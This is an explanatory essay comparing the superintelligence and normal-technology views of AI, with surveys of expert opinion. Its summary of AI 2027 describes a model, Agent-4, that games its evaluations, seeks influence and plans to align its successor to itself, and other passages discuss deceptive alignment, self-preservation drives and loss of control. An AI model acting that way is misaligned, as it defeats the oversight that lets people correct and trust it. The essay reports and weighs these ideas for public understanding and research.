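# Superintelligence or normal technology: how two worldviews read the same claims about advanced AI

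## The two worldviews and where they come from

The superintelligence worldview and the normal-technology worldview are rival accounts of what artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming. People who hold the first think that AI will probably become a highly autonomous agent far more capable than any person, and that how dangerous the technology is depends on this transition. People who hold the second regard AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to come over decades as people gradually put it to use, and they think people can keep it under control.

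The worldview a person holds tends to settle many other questions about AI. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) traced the most urgent arguments over AI policy to disagreement about whether AI is "normal". That is probably a little too neat, because people also disagree about values and about whom they trust with power, but it fits many cases. For example, someone who expects a superintelligence within a few years has reason to want very few organisations able to build one, while someone who expects AI to be more like electricity has reason to fear that concentration.

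### The superintelligence worldview

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the view its modern form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). By superintelligence he meant an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Much of his argument rests on two ideas from a paper he wrote in 2012. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a system could be brilliant at achieving its goals even if they were trivial or monstrous. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different goals would have reason to want the same intermediate things, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. His best-known illustration is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A capable enough system would seek power and raw materials, which are useful for almost any goal, and it could harm people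 without wishing to by taking materials they need to live.

Bostrom wrote about agents in the abstract, before modern chatbots existed. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), applies the argument to specific systems and dates. Kokotajlo had worked at the AI company OpenAI, and the team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The paper tells a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose managers prioritize AI that speeds up AI research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a system that does the work of the best human coder, but faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. By August its AI matches the best humans at all the cognitive work of AI research. In December it has a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. This progress comes from recursive self-improvement,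 in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The public sees little of this because OpenBrain keeps its strongest models in-house.

AI 2027 updates Bostrom's account of where an AI's bad goals come from. OpenBrain's engineers cannot write goals into a neural network. They can only reward behaviour, and they can reward honesty only where they can check it. A model called Agent-4 comes out of this training with the drives that scored well, including finishing tasks, advancing AI research and gaining influence. It has not absorbed the company's document on how it should behave. This is a failure of alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Agent-4 does not try to escape. It keeps working because a good record will earn it the job of designing its successor, which it plans to align to itself. The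 company's researchers find worrying signs but no proof, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, in which humans remain in control. AI 2027 does not present either ending as advice.

The title *AI 2027* is easy to misread. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates at the time of publication were somewhat later.

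In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, published a starker statement of the worldview, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals that bring them into conflict with humanity, and that humanity would lose decisively. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the central claim is that people lose control *by default* if they build superhuman AI, which is stronger than saying they might. Yudkowsky and Soares want development to halt at once. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, contrasted the pair with "incrementalists", who also worry about superintelligence but prefer a moderate tone that maintains good relations with academia, industry and government.

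Without the stories, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can become far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Human ability is not a natural ceiling.
2. The last stretch will probably go quickly, because AI will be doing much of the AI research. A rapid rise of this sort is an intelligence explosion.
3. The resulting systems will be agents, which pursue goals over long periods without much supervision.
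4. Developers cannot reliably choose those goals or check them. A system with the wrong ones has reason to behave well for as long as people are testing it.
5. If a far more capable agent wants something incompatible with what people want, the agent prevails, and nobody gets a second try.

Each step needs its own defence, and people in this camp are not equally sure of all of them. Yudkowsky and Soares say the conflict of goals will happen, while Kokotajlo and colleagues thought it worth writing an ending in which people muddle through.

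### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University about two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. The timing was a coincidence. They wanted to state a worldview and left point-by-point rebuttals for later. Their sentence "AI is normal technology" combines three statements.

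The view that AI is a normal technology combines a description, a prediction and a prescription. The description is that present-day AI is a tool, and that thinking of it as a humanlike mind is a poor guide to its effects on society. The prediction is that, for the foreseeable future, people and organisations will stay in charge, transformative effects will take decades, and a growing share of human work will go into specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. The prescription is that people can and should keep control of AI, which requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

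A person can accept most of the description and reject the prediction. The prediction depends partly on people following the prescription. If companies and governments ignore that advice and give AI systems a great deal of power, the forecast of continued human control will fail, even though the advice may have been sound. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this in their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), where they write that human and political choices could lead to radically different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*.

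The normal technology worldview holds that advances in AI capability bring benefits and harms only once people put them to use. Developers must first turn a laboratory advance into products and make those available to users, which is called deployment. People and organisations must then adopt the products and rearrange their work around them, a much slower process called diffusion. On this view, people can steer AI's effects at many points along the way.

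Real-world constraints slow the development of useful AI capabilities well before diffusion begins. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, which improved the driving further. But this took over two decades because nobody could safely let the cars make their mistakes at scale. Narayanan and Kapoor see this capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do on a good attempt and what it does dependably, wherever errors have serious consequences.

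People who see AI as normal technology also distrust test scores. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of bar exam candidates. But the exam tests knowledge of the subject, which language models are good at retrieving, much more than the practical skills lawyers use every day. This is a concern about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people take it to measure.

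### What "normal" does not mean

The word "normal" has been a problem from the start. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* wrote that it calls to mind smartphones, apps and autocorrect. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in their guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to show that they reject the idea that AI is an exception to the history of technology.

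Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as transformative as electricity, which their essay mentions in its second sentence. They place their own expectations about labour towards the aggressive end of what economists in the field expect. A normal technology can also do harm. Thompson notes that new technologies have normally brought speculative bubbles, monopolies that governments had to break up or regulate, lost occupations, and years of dangerous practice before safety rules caught up, as in American coal mining and meatpacking.

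Narayanan and Kapoor call AI normal without claiming that it is predictable. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) carried the objection that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree, as far as social effects go. They hold that these effects arise from how people and a technology interact, which makes them hard to predict from the technology alone. They write that hardly anyone foresaw how many people would take up AI companions, and that the AI manipulation of elections many had called imminent did not happen. They also point to Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the years to 2026. They judge his predictions about the technology eerily accurate and his predictions about society mostly wrong in direction, and Kokotajlo conceded the point about society.

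"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's effects will be slow even if capabilities keep rising fast. It does not claim that progress has stalled. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay, therefore found it strange that interest in it jumped when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. On their account, a new model should not win or lose them supporters, whether it is weak or spectacular.

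Because of that last point, the view is hard to test against headlines, and so is its rival. In May 2026 Thompson observed that economic growth was average and American unemployment was below 5 per cent, three and a half years after ChatGPT. He took this as fitting the normal-technology case, and it does. But Kokotajlo and colleagues also imagined a fairly recognisable late 2026, with a strong stock market, a miserable job market for junior programmers and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington. Their story becomes unfamiliar only in 2027, so a calm economy before then is less useful for deciding between the two views than it seems.

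### Power in place of intelligence

Bostrom's successors reason from intelligence, which they picture as a scale with a mouse low down, a human higher up, and an AI that keeps rising. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the scale. They argue that intelligence has no good definition that works across species, let alone one that allows measurement along a single line. In their view, the effects of AI depend on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment.

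Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge, tools and institutions let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that people today are already "superintelligent" by the standard of a human without technology. The fair comparison is therefore between an AI and people who use AI themselves. In that comparison, Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess, where speed of calculation lets the machine win easily.

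"AI as Normal Technology" divides the danger into two steps. Growing capability might give AI systems great power, and that power might then lead to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they propose to prevent the first step by keeping capable systems from acquiring that much power. In their reading, people with the superintelligence worldview have given up on preventing the first step and hope instead that alignment will keep an immensely powerful system from acting against human interests.

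In reply, the *AI 2027* team defended the word "superintelligence" in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They borrowed a joke from a mock-serious 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has no single definition either. It is unclear whether a snake twelve metres long and as thin as an arm is larger than a man, or whether a hot-air balloon is if one goes by weight, but people can still say that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. In the same way, they argue, it may be pointless to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who refused to say so would predict both of them badly.

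This seems right as a defence of the concept, because a word with fuzzy edges can still be useful for extreme cases. But it does not answer the other half of the argument, because a system might be vastly more capable than people and still have no access to anything that matters. The team say they are unsure how much settling this question would change a person's overall view, since Narayanan and Kapoor agree that dangerously capable systems are worth discussing.

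The two worldviews still disagree about whether capability automatically leads to power. *AI 2027* supports either reading. In its scenario, Agent-4 becomes dangerous largely because OpenBrain puts it in charge of the company's cybersecurity and much of its daily operations. On the normal-technology view, this is a reckless decision that a board or a regulator could have forbidden. People who hold the superintelligence view think any company with a rival two months behind would do the same, and that a sufficiently capable system would gain power some other way if it had to.

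### Capability, autonomy and harm

Most of the disagreement comes down to three assumptions.

| | Superintelligence worldview | Normal-technology worldview |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability: what sets its limit?** | Mainly the design of the system and the computing power behind it. Once AI does AI research, it can push the limit back itself. | Mainly the world outside the system: the cost of errors, slow real-world testing, unwritten knowledge, law and institutions. Better design does not remove these. |
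| **Autonomy: agent or tool?** | An agent, with goals that its developers did not choose and may be unable to detect. | A tool. How much it does unsupervised is a decision for people and organisations. |
| **Harm: where does it begin?** | In the laboratory, possibly before any public release, once a misaligned system is too capable to restrain. | In use, through accidents, misuse and the ordinary pursuit of profit and power. |

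Each worldview's claims support one another. If the limits on capability lie outside the machine, no system gets far ahead overnight, and people have years to notice faults and decide how much to delegate to AI. If AI can overcome its own limits, people may not have that time, and what happens inside one company within a few months matters more than all later choices about adoption.

The paperclip story shows how far apart the two views of harm are. Narayanan and Kapoor think it depends on a false picture of how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ran red lights or stole them, they argue, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. That is a good answer to the worry about a clumsy, literal-minded machine, but a much weaker one to the worry about Agent-4, which passes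 its tests because it understands them. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this and separately address deceptive alignment, in which a system appears aligned until it has enough power. They accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, and they consider it an important engineering problem for developers to work on with better detection and with safeguards outside the model. People with the superintelligence worldview see the same laboratory findings as early signs of a system that will eventually evade every detector.

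For that reason, "AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could tell. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until more measurements settled the matter. It argues that nuclear war is different because the uncertainty is about how events will unfold, which observation will not resolve. The AI Futures Project replies that this distinction fails, since a being with perfect foresight would put either risk at 0 or 100 per cent, and forecasters disagree wildly about nuclear war too. It also points to early March 2020, when some people thought the case for a coming pandemic rested on too many unproven assumptions to act on. The reply looks stronger on the distinction itself, but it gives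 no reason to dispute the paper's practical suggestion that research into whether such systems would really arise is valuable.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about harms that don't require a rogue machine: entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations, surveillance, and the decay of a free press. The two worldviews can lead to conflicting policies. Nonproliferation, which means restricting who can build or obtain powerful AI, might help contain a superintelligence, but it concentrates the market and leaves everyone dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses. Resilience means strengthening society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Many resilience measures, such as whistleblower protections and early-warning systems, suit either future. Others, such as encouraging the open release of models, help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligence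 harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, and they doubt that a compromise between the two approaches would work.

### Why each view looks obvious from inside

Narayanan and Kapoor use "worldview" to mean a tight bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, tools for finding things out, predictions and possibly values that support one another. They assume that AI resembles earlier technologies closely enough for the old patterns to apply unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. They are therefore wary of the word "superintelligence", which they think assumes the opposite without saying so, and of forecasts that attach a probability to its arrival. They prefer to divide "AI" into methods, products and uses, and ask how fast each one progresses.

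They also appear to have coined the label "superintelligence worldview". The essay uses "the superintelligence view", and the later guide uses the longer phrase. It is unclear whether anyone used it earlier, but either way the name came from critics. The AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with the essay "paradigmatic", which concedes much of the point about bundles.

Conversations between the two sides tend to stall over requests for detailed scenarios. When the team behind *AI 2027* asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world will look like in 2027, they said it will look much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, arguing that detailed scenarios make sense only to someone who already expects a transformation at a particular date. The other side considers the lack of a scenario a defect. The AI Futures Project could not get a timeline from them, so it guessed 50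 to 100 years, based on a passing analogy with the gap between industrialisation and electrification. The complaint has some merit, because a view without dates is harder to prove wrong.

According to the guide, two contradictory worldviews can each seem almost tautological to the people who hold them. Narayanan and Kapoor think they are making only a very weak claim, that the effects of a technology depend on how people deploy and use it. Someone on the other side can say that if an AI outthinks all of humanity and has aims of its own, its arrival will matter more than anything people do with it afterwards, which sounds just as hard to deny. Each statement is close to true by definition once the listener has pictured the kind of AI it assumes. The first assumes that AI stays something people use, and the second that it becomes something that acts. Neither assumption is true by definition,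 and evidence bears on both.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is little middle ground between the two worldviews, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. This is in tension with another passage in the same guide, where they say that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. For example, a reader might expect slow adoption across the economy and still fear what a few laboratories do in private.

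The two camps also overlap more than the titles suggest. In November 2025 they signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, the *AI 2027* team accepts that, broadly speaking, AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Strong AGI here means AI that learns, adapts, generalises, acts alone and coordinates at least as well as top humans. A footnote adds that the team thinks AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, particularly if it matches top humans at many jobs well before it matches them at nearly all.

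## What surveys show when people judge the same written description

If each worldview has its own picture of AI, people with different worldviews should respond differently to the same description of a future system, and each person's answers about several such descriptions should be consistent with one another. Researchers have surveyed AI experts, economists and the public about such descriptions. These surveys mostly collected forecasts and opinions, so what respondents pictured has to be partly inferred. A clean experiment would give both camps the same description and then ask what they had pictured.

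### Two clusters among AI experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.) The invitation went to about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and roughly one in ten replied. The survey used one definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): AI systems that are "better at STEM research than the best human scientists" and may have other advanced abilities. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

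Their answers formed two clusters. People who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that talk of catastrophic risk is overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Field calls this the "AI as controllable tool" view. People in the other cluster, "AI as uncontrollable agent", expected sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control on their own, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The clusters resemble the two worldviews, but the tool cluster is cruder than anything Narayanan and Kapoor have argued. They rely on many outside safeguards, not on an off switch.

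An optional question let respondents name the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One named the belief that AI will eventually act in a way that destroys humans, and another named the belief that people can turn off AIs that misbehave.

The clusters also differ on when humanity *should* build AGI, which is a different question from when they expect it to be built. Among the people Field surveyed, those who wanted AGI soon gave the off-switch statement an average rating of 3.4, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. This is unsurprising, because someone who trusts the off switch has little reason to wait.

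Field also measured how well people knew some terms from AI safety research. Instrumental convergence is Bostrom's idea that different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. Of those surveyed, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises.

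The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated is −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who start to worry about AI go and read about it. A link between knowing a concept and holding a belief also doesn't show that the belief is true. People who can define transubstantiation, for example, are more likely to be Catholic. A sceptic could argue instead that worried people are less informed, because the most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. Safety researchers made up 9.3 per cent of the sample, or about ten people, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

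Field also ran a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. Field takes this as a sign that the worldviews are robust. That may be right, but only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, and five minutes of reading is unlikely to change many people's minds on any subject.

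### The same future, described as tasks and as jobs

A much larger survey of researchers provides stronger evidence that wording matters. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The survey questions, asked in October 2023, described the point at which machines outperform people at everything in two ways.

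The first description was of "high-level machine intelligence", which the world reaches "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second was of "full automation of labor", which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation counts as fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Both descriptions included instructions to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

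In the 2023 survey, the forecast that machines could do every task reached a 50 per cent chance in 2047 (1,714 people answered), and the forecast for every occupation reached it in 2116 (774 people). Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50 per cent, so these are not quite median dates.

A newer survey, the fourth in the series, shows the same pattern. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, it took place in December 2024 and its results came out in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. The researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. They think staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to at the venues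 the sample came from.

| Survey round | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is hard to justify. A job consists of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, or be very close. When AI Impacts, the group that runs the surveys, announced the 2023 results, it noted that the two questions got very different answers "as always". Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They point out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents also had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers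 would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

That sequence seems a likely cause. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon has pictured a hospital, a patient and what can go wrong, while "every task" is more likely to suggest a list of things to test a machine on. If so, the same researchers lean towards one worldview or the other depending on what the question brings to mind. The surveys did not test this explanation.

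Even rewording a question without adding content can change the answers substantially. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to reach a given probability, and the other half how probable the milestone was by a given year. For machines that can do every task, the 50 per cent point was 17 years away in the first version and 34 in the second. The 2047 date quoted as the year AI researchers expect combines answers to both versions.

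The same is true of questions about danger. In the 2024 round, according to Portfolio, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the average was 18.3 per cent. The same report mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The samples and methods differ, and a person can consistently see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and still worry more about immediate problems. But a journalist could cite the 10 per cent figure as evidence that the field fears superintelligence, or the 3 per cent figure as evidence that it does not.

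*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a question worded as in the researchers' survey. The median answer was 10.0 per cent, and nine-tenths of the answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than among human experts. Because models learn from largely overlapping text, this fits the idea that much of the human spread comes from differences in what readers already believe. The evidence is weak, though, because the models may be repeating published survey results.

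### Disagreement about the present

Uncertainty about the future might explain disagreement over when AGI will arrive, but not over whether it already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a survey of 103 AI researchers by the technology publication Cybernews in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of those who answered, 22.3 per cent said AGI already exists, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, and 3.9 per cent said nobody can build it. Because the sample is small, the first figure could easily be off by eight percentage points.

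All these people can use roughly the same public products, so they probably disagree partly about the definition. "At least as well as a well-trained person" could describe a system's best attempt or its ordinary performance over a working week. Because of the capability-reliability gap, two researchers who agree on the facts could answer "already" and "not for years" if they read the phrase differently.

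Experience with the technology may also matter. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. The samples were 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, who answered mostly the same questions, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (PyTorchKR, 2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Thirty-nine per cent of the adults and 91 per cent of the staff said AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

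Still, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link very similar in strength. Anthropic's staff seem to expect more capable machines than the public does, but to reason from capability to jobs in much the same way. This is some evidence against the idea that each worldview is a self-contained set of beliefs, at least where jobs are concerned. It does not show whose expectations are better, because the staff see more of the technology than the public does but also have a large stake in it.

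### How readers complete a description

A description of a future AI system is usually only a sentence or two long, so readers have to supply the rest. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has hosted many prominent people in AI. Of the 1,943 conclusions they found, 76 per cent rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Speakers stated 95 per cent of their forecasts, but left out about 40 per cent of the definitions their arguments depended on and about a third of the claims about what causes what. Listeners therefore hear the forecast but have to guess what its words mean. The language models also had to infer the unstated premises, and two human coders checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

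With AI, readers mostly have to fill in four things: how fast events move, how reliably the system works, what goals it has, and who can use it. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a study of economic forecasts that offers a good example. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts).

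Participants judged written scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can run research labs semi-autonomously, write high-quality novels and complete complex projects with oversight. In the "rapid" one, as Futurism summarises it, AI could "complete years of research in a matter of days", produce prize-winning music and writing, and act with as much agency as a chief executive. On average, the economists gave the moderate scenario a 47 per cent chance and the rapid one 14 per cent. The remaining 39 per cent presumably covers slower progress.

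Someone with the superintelligence worldview will probably assume that "research" in the rapid scenario includes AI research, so a system that does years of it in days will have a much better successor within weeks. From the comparison to a chief executive, they will probably infer that the system is reliable enough to be left alone, has ambitions, and can outmanoeuvre the people who are supposed to supervise it. They will probably also picture a company running thousands of copies in-house before anyone outside knows.

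Someone with the normal-technology worldview can read the same description and picture a much less radical system. "Research" means reading, calculating and drafting, while a drug trial still takes as long as patients take to get better or worse. The system sometimes does years of work in days, and people then spend months finding out which results are correct. A chief executive answers to a board, signs contracts, obeys the law and can lose the job. Customers use the system through an ordinary product with usage limits and logs.

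The scenario, as summarised, is compatible with both readings, which matters when people base other forecasts on it. Asked to assume rapid progress, the economists expected the share of working-age Americans who have a job or are looking for one to fall from about 61.9 per cent now to 59.3 per cent by 2030. Chivers (2026) writes in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, which appears to cover the same study, that economic growth in the fastest scenarios could reach levels not seen since the Second World War. Wealth would be much less equally shared, but the study described the resulting economy as different, though "not unrecognizably so".

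These answers seem bizarre to someone who pictured the first system, because machines do years of research in days and yet the workforce shrinks by only 2.6 percentage points. They seem sensible to someone who pictured the second, and even a little dramatic for so short a period. The economists presumably assumed that firms would take years to reorganise around such systems, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about diffusion, and they may be right. But we can't tell from the forecast whether the economists considered the stronger reading and rejected it or never thought of it.

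Koçak and colleagues found that disputes about existential risk come mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect, so better definitions would help but would not settle them. They compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. 82 per cent of these pairs contradicted each other, against 37 per cent for AI and jobs and 26 per cent for AI and human relationships, so most of the existential-risk dispute is real. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who thinks catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks controlling superintelligence is impossible in the long run, agree on the present state of the technology and on how bad extinction would be. They disagree about matters such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

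So what readers add to a description is often a belief about how the world works, which people do not give up easily. Koçak and colleagues compare their method with an earlier adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Small groups of experts on AI risk spent months in structured discussion and converged very little. Like the podcast analysis, the project suggested that the disagreement came more from different models of cause and effect, and different ideas of intelligence and control, than from different moral values.

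### "What will 2035 look like?"

One way to fix a vague description is to add detail, as *AI 2027* does. It describes events month by month, so readers can say exactly where they stop believing it. Narayanan and Kapoor declined to write a similarly detailed scenario for 2035 or 2045, and the unpredictability of human choices was only one of their reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve measurement of the present than make predictions, for two reasons. First, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* compares the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about what an industrial world might be like but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. Second, they argue that people may be unable to tell whether someone has built AGI even after the event, so nobody may be able to score the predictions. The Cybernews results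 suggest they may be right, since some researchers think someone has already built it. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early-warning system for capabilities that could transform a field.

The case for writing scenarios is that it makes people commit to specific claims. A description of a radiologist's workday in 2035 can turn out wrong, whereas "gradual" can describe almost any year. Writing a scenario also exposes assumptions the author had not noticed. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions are useful now because they were specific enough for others to see where he went wrong.

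Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they say in the guide that conditional forecasting is meaningful only within the other worldview. The economists made conditional forecasts for 2030, and few of them seem to expect an imminent transformation. A conditional forecast estimates what would follow *if* AI could do certain things by a certain date, so a person can make one without believing that it will. Narayanan and Kapoor already do this without numbers when they say effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept rising fast. Adding numbers for the next five years would make their view easier to test. Their refusal to give numbers is more reasonable for 2045, because the answer would depend on inventions and laws that nobody has thought of yet.

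According to Portfolio, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which polls experts repeatedly, expect generative AI to assist with 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10 per cent. The median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

Talking may work better than exchanging scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor thought Scott Alexander's written reply mostly talked past them, partly because they did not share his cruxes, the questions whose answers would change a person's overall view. They report in the guide that eight to ten moderated conversations with various opponents over a year went better, because each side could ask naive questions along the way. This is only their account, but it makes sense if the problem is that people read unstated assumptions into each other's sentences.

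### More than two camps

Field found two clusters partly because of the questions. The nine statements came from objections to AI safety that experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews, so the survey was bound to sort people by their attitude to AI safety. The sorting was also loose, since Field's diagram links two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25, a level at which one belief is a poor guide to the other. Answers to a question about whether some AIs might have a welfare that people should care about did not follow the clusters, and 57 per cent agreed.

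The typical AI researcher fits neither worldview well. Grace and colleagues asked about an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research, and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. But the median estimate was only a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of matching them at every task, rising to 60 per cent within thirty years. These answers suggest much slower progress than *AI 2027* describes, though still a much stranger change than the one electricity brought.

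*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) objects to dividing people into a different pair of camps, Ethics and Alignment. Ethics is the stereotype of people who care about present harms such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers, and Alignment is the stereotype of people who fear extinction. The paper lists questions on which people disagree without following either stereotype, including whether anyone can quantify intelligence, whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, and how much choice societies have about where technology goes.

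The same objection applies to the two worldviews. A person might expect AI to take over most paid work within a decade and still think governments can decide how that happens. Those beliefs are consistent, although the guide warns that mixing the worldviews risks an inconsistent hodgepodge. Bristow and colleagues do not measure how common such combinations are, but they concede that many of the differences between the worldviews stem from disagreement about how likely AI is to escape control. The division into two camps may therefore fit opinion on that question without fitting opinion about AI in general.

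Some critics reject the choice between the two worldviews. Henry Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025) describes a strange technological future that is neither normal nor like the usual picture of runaway superhuman AI. Farrell, a political scientist, proposes a third starting point that he developed with the statistician Cosma Shalizi and others. He groups large language models with markets and bureaucracies, as vast systems for processing information that no single person could handle. A price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model does something comparable with the written culture it was trained on.

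On this view, AI is neither an agent nor a tool. A market has no goals, so it is not an agent like Agent-4, and nobody wields it as a tool. It can still expand into new areas of life and ruin people without anyone deciding that it should. Farrell therefore wants to know how AI changes relations among people and who gains from the change. He thinks computer scientists are poorly equipped to answer these questions and social scientists are not ready to. He says that Narayanan and Kapoor leave room for large social consequences but make few specific arguments about what they will be.

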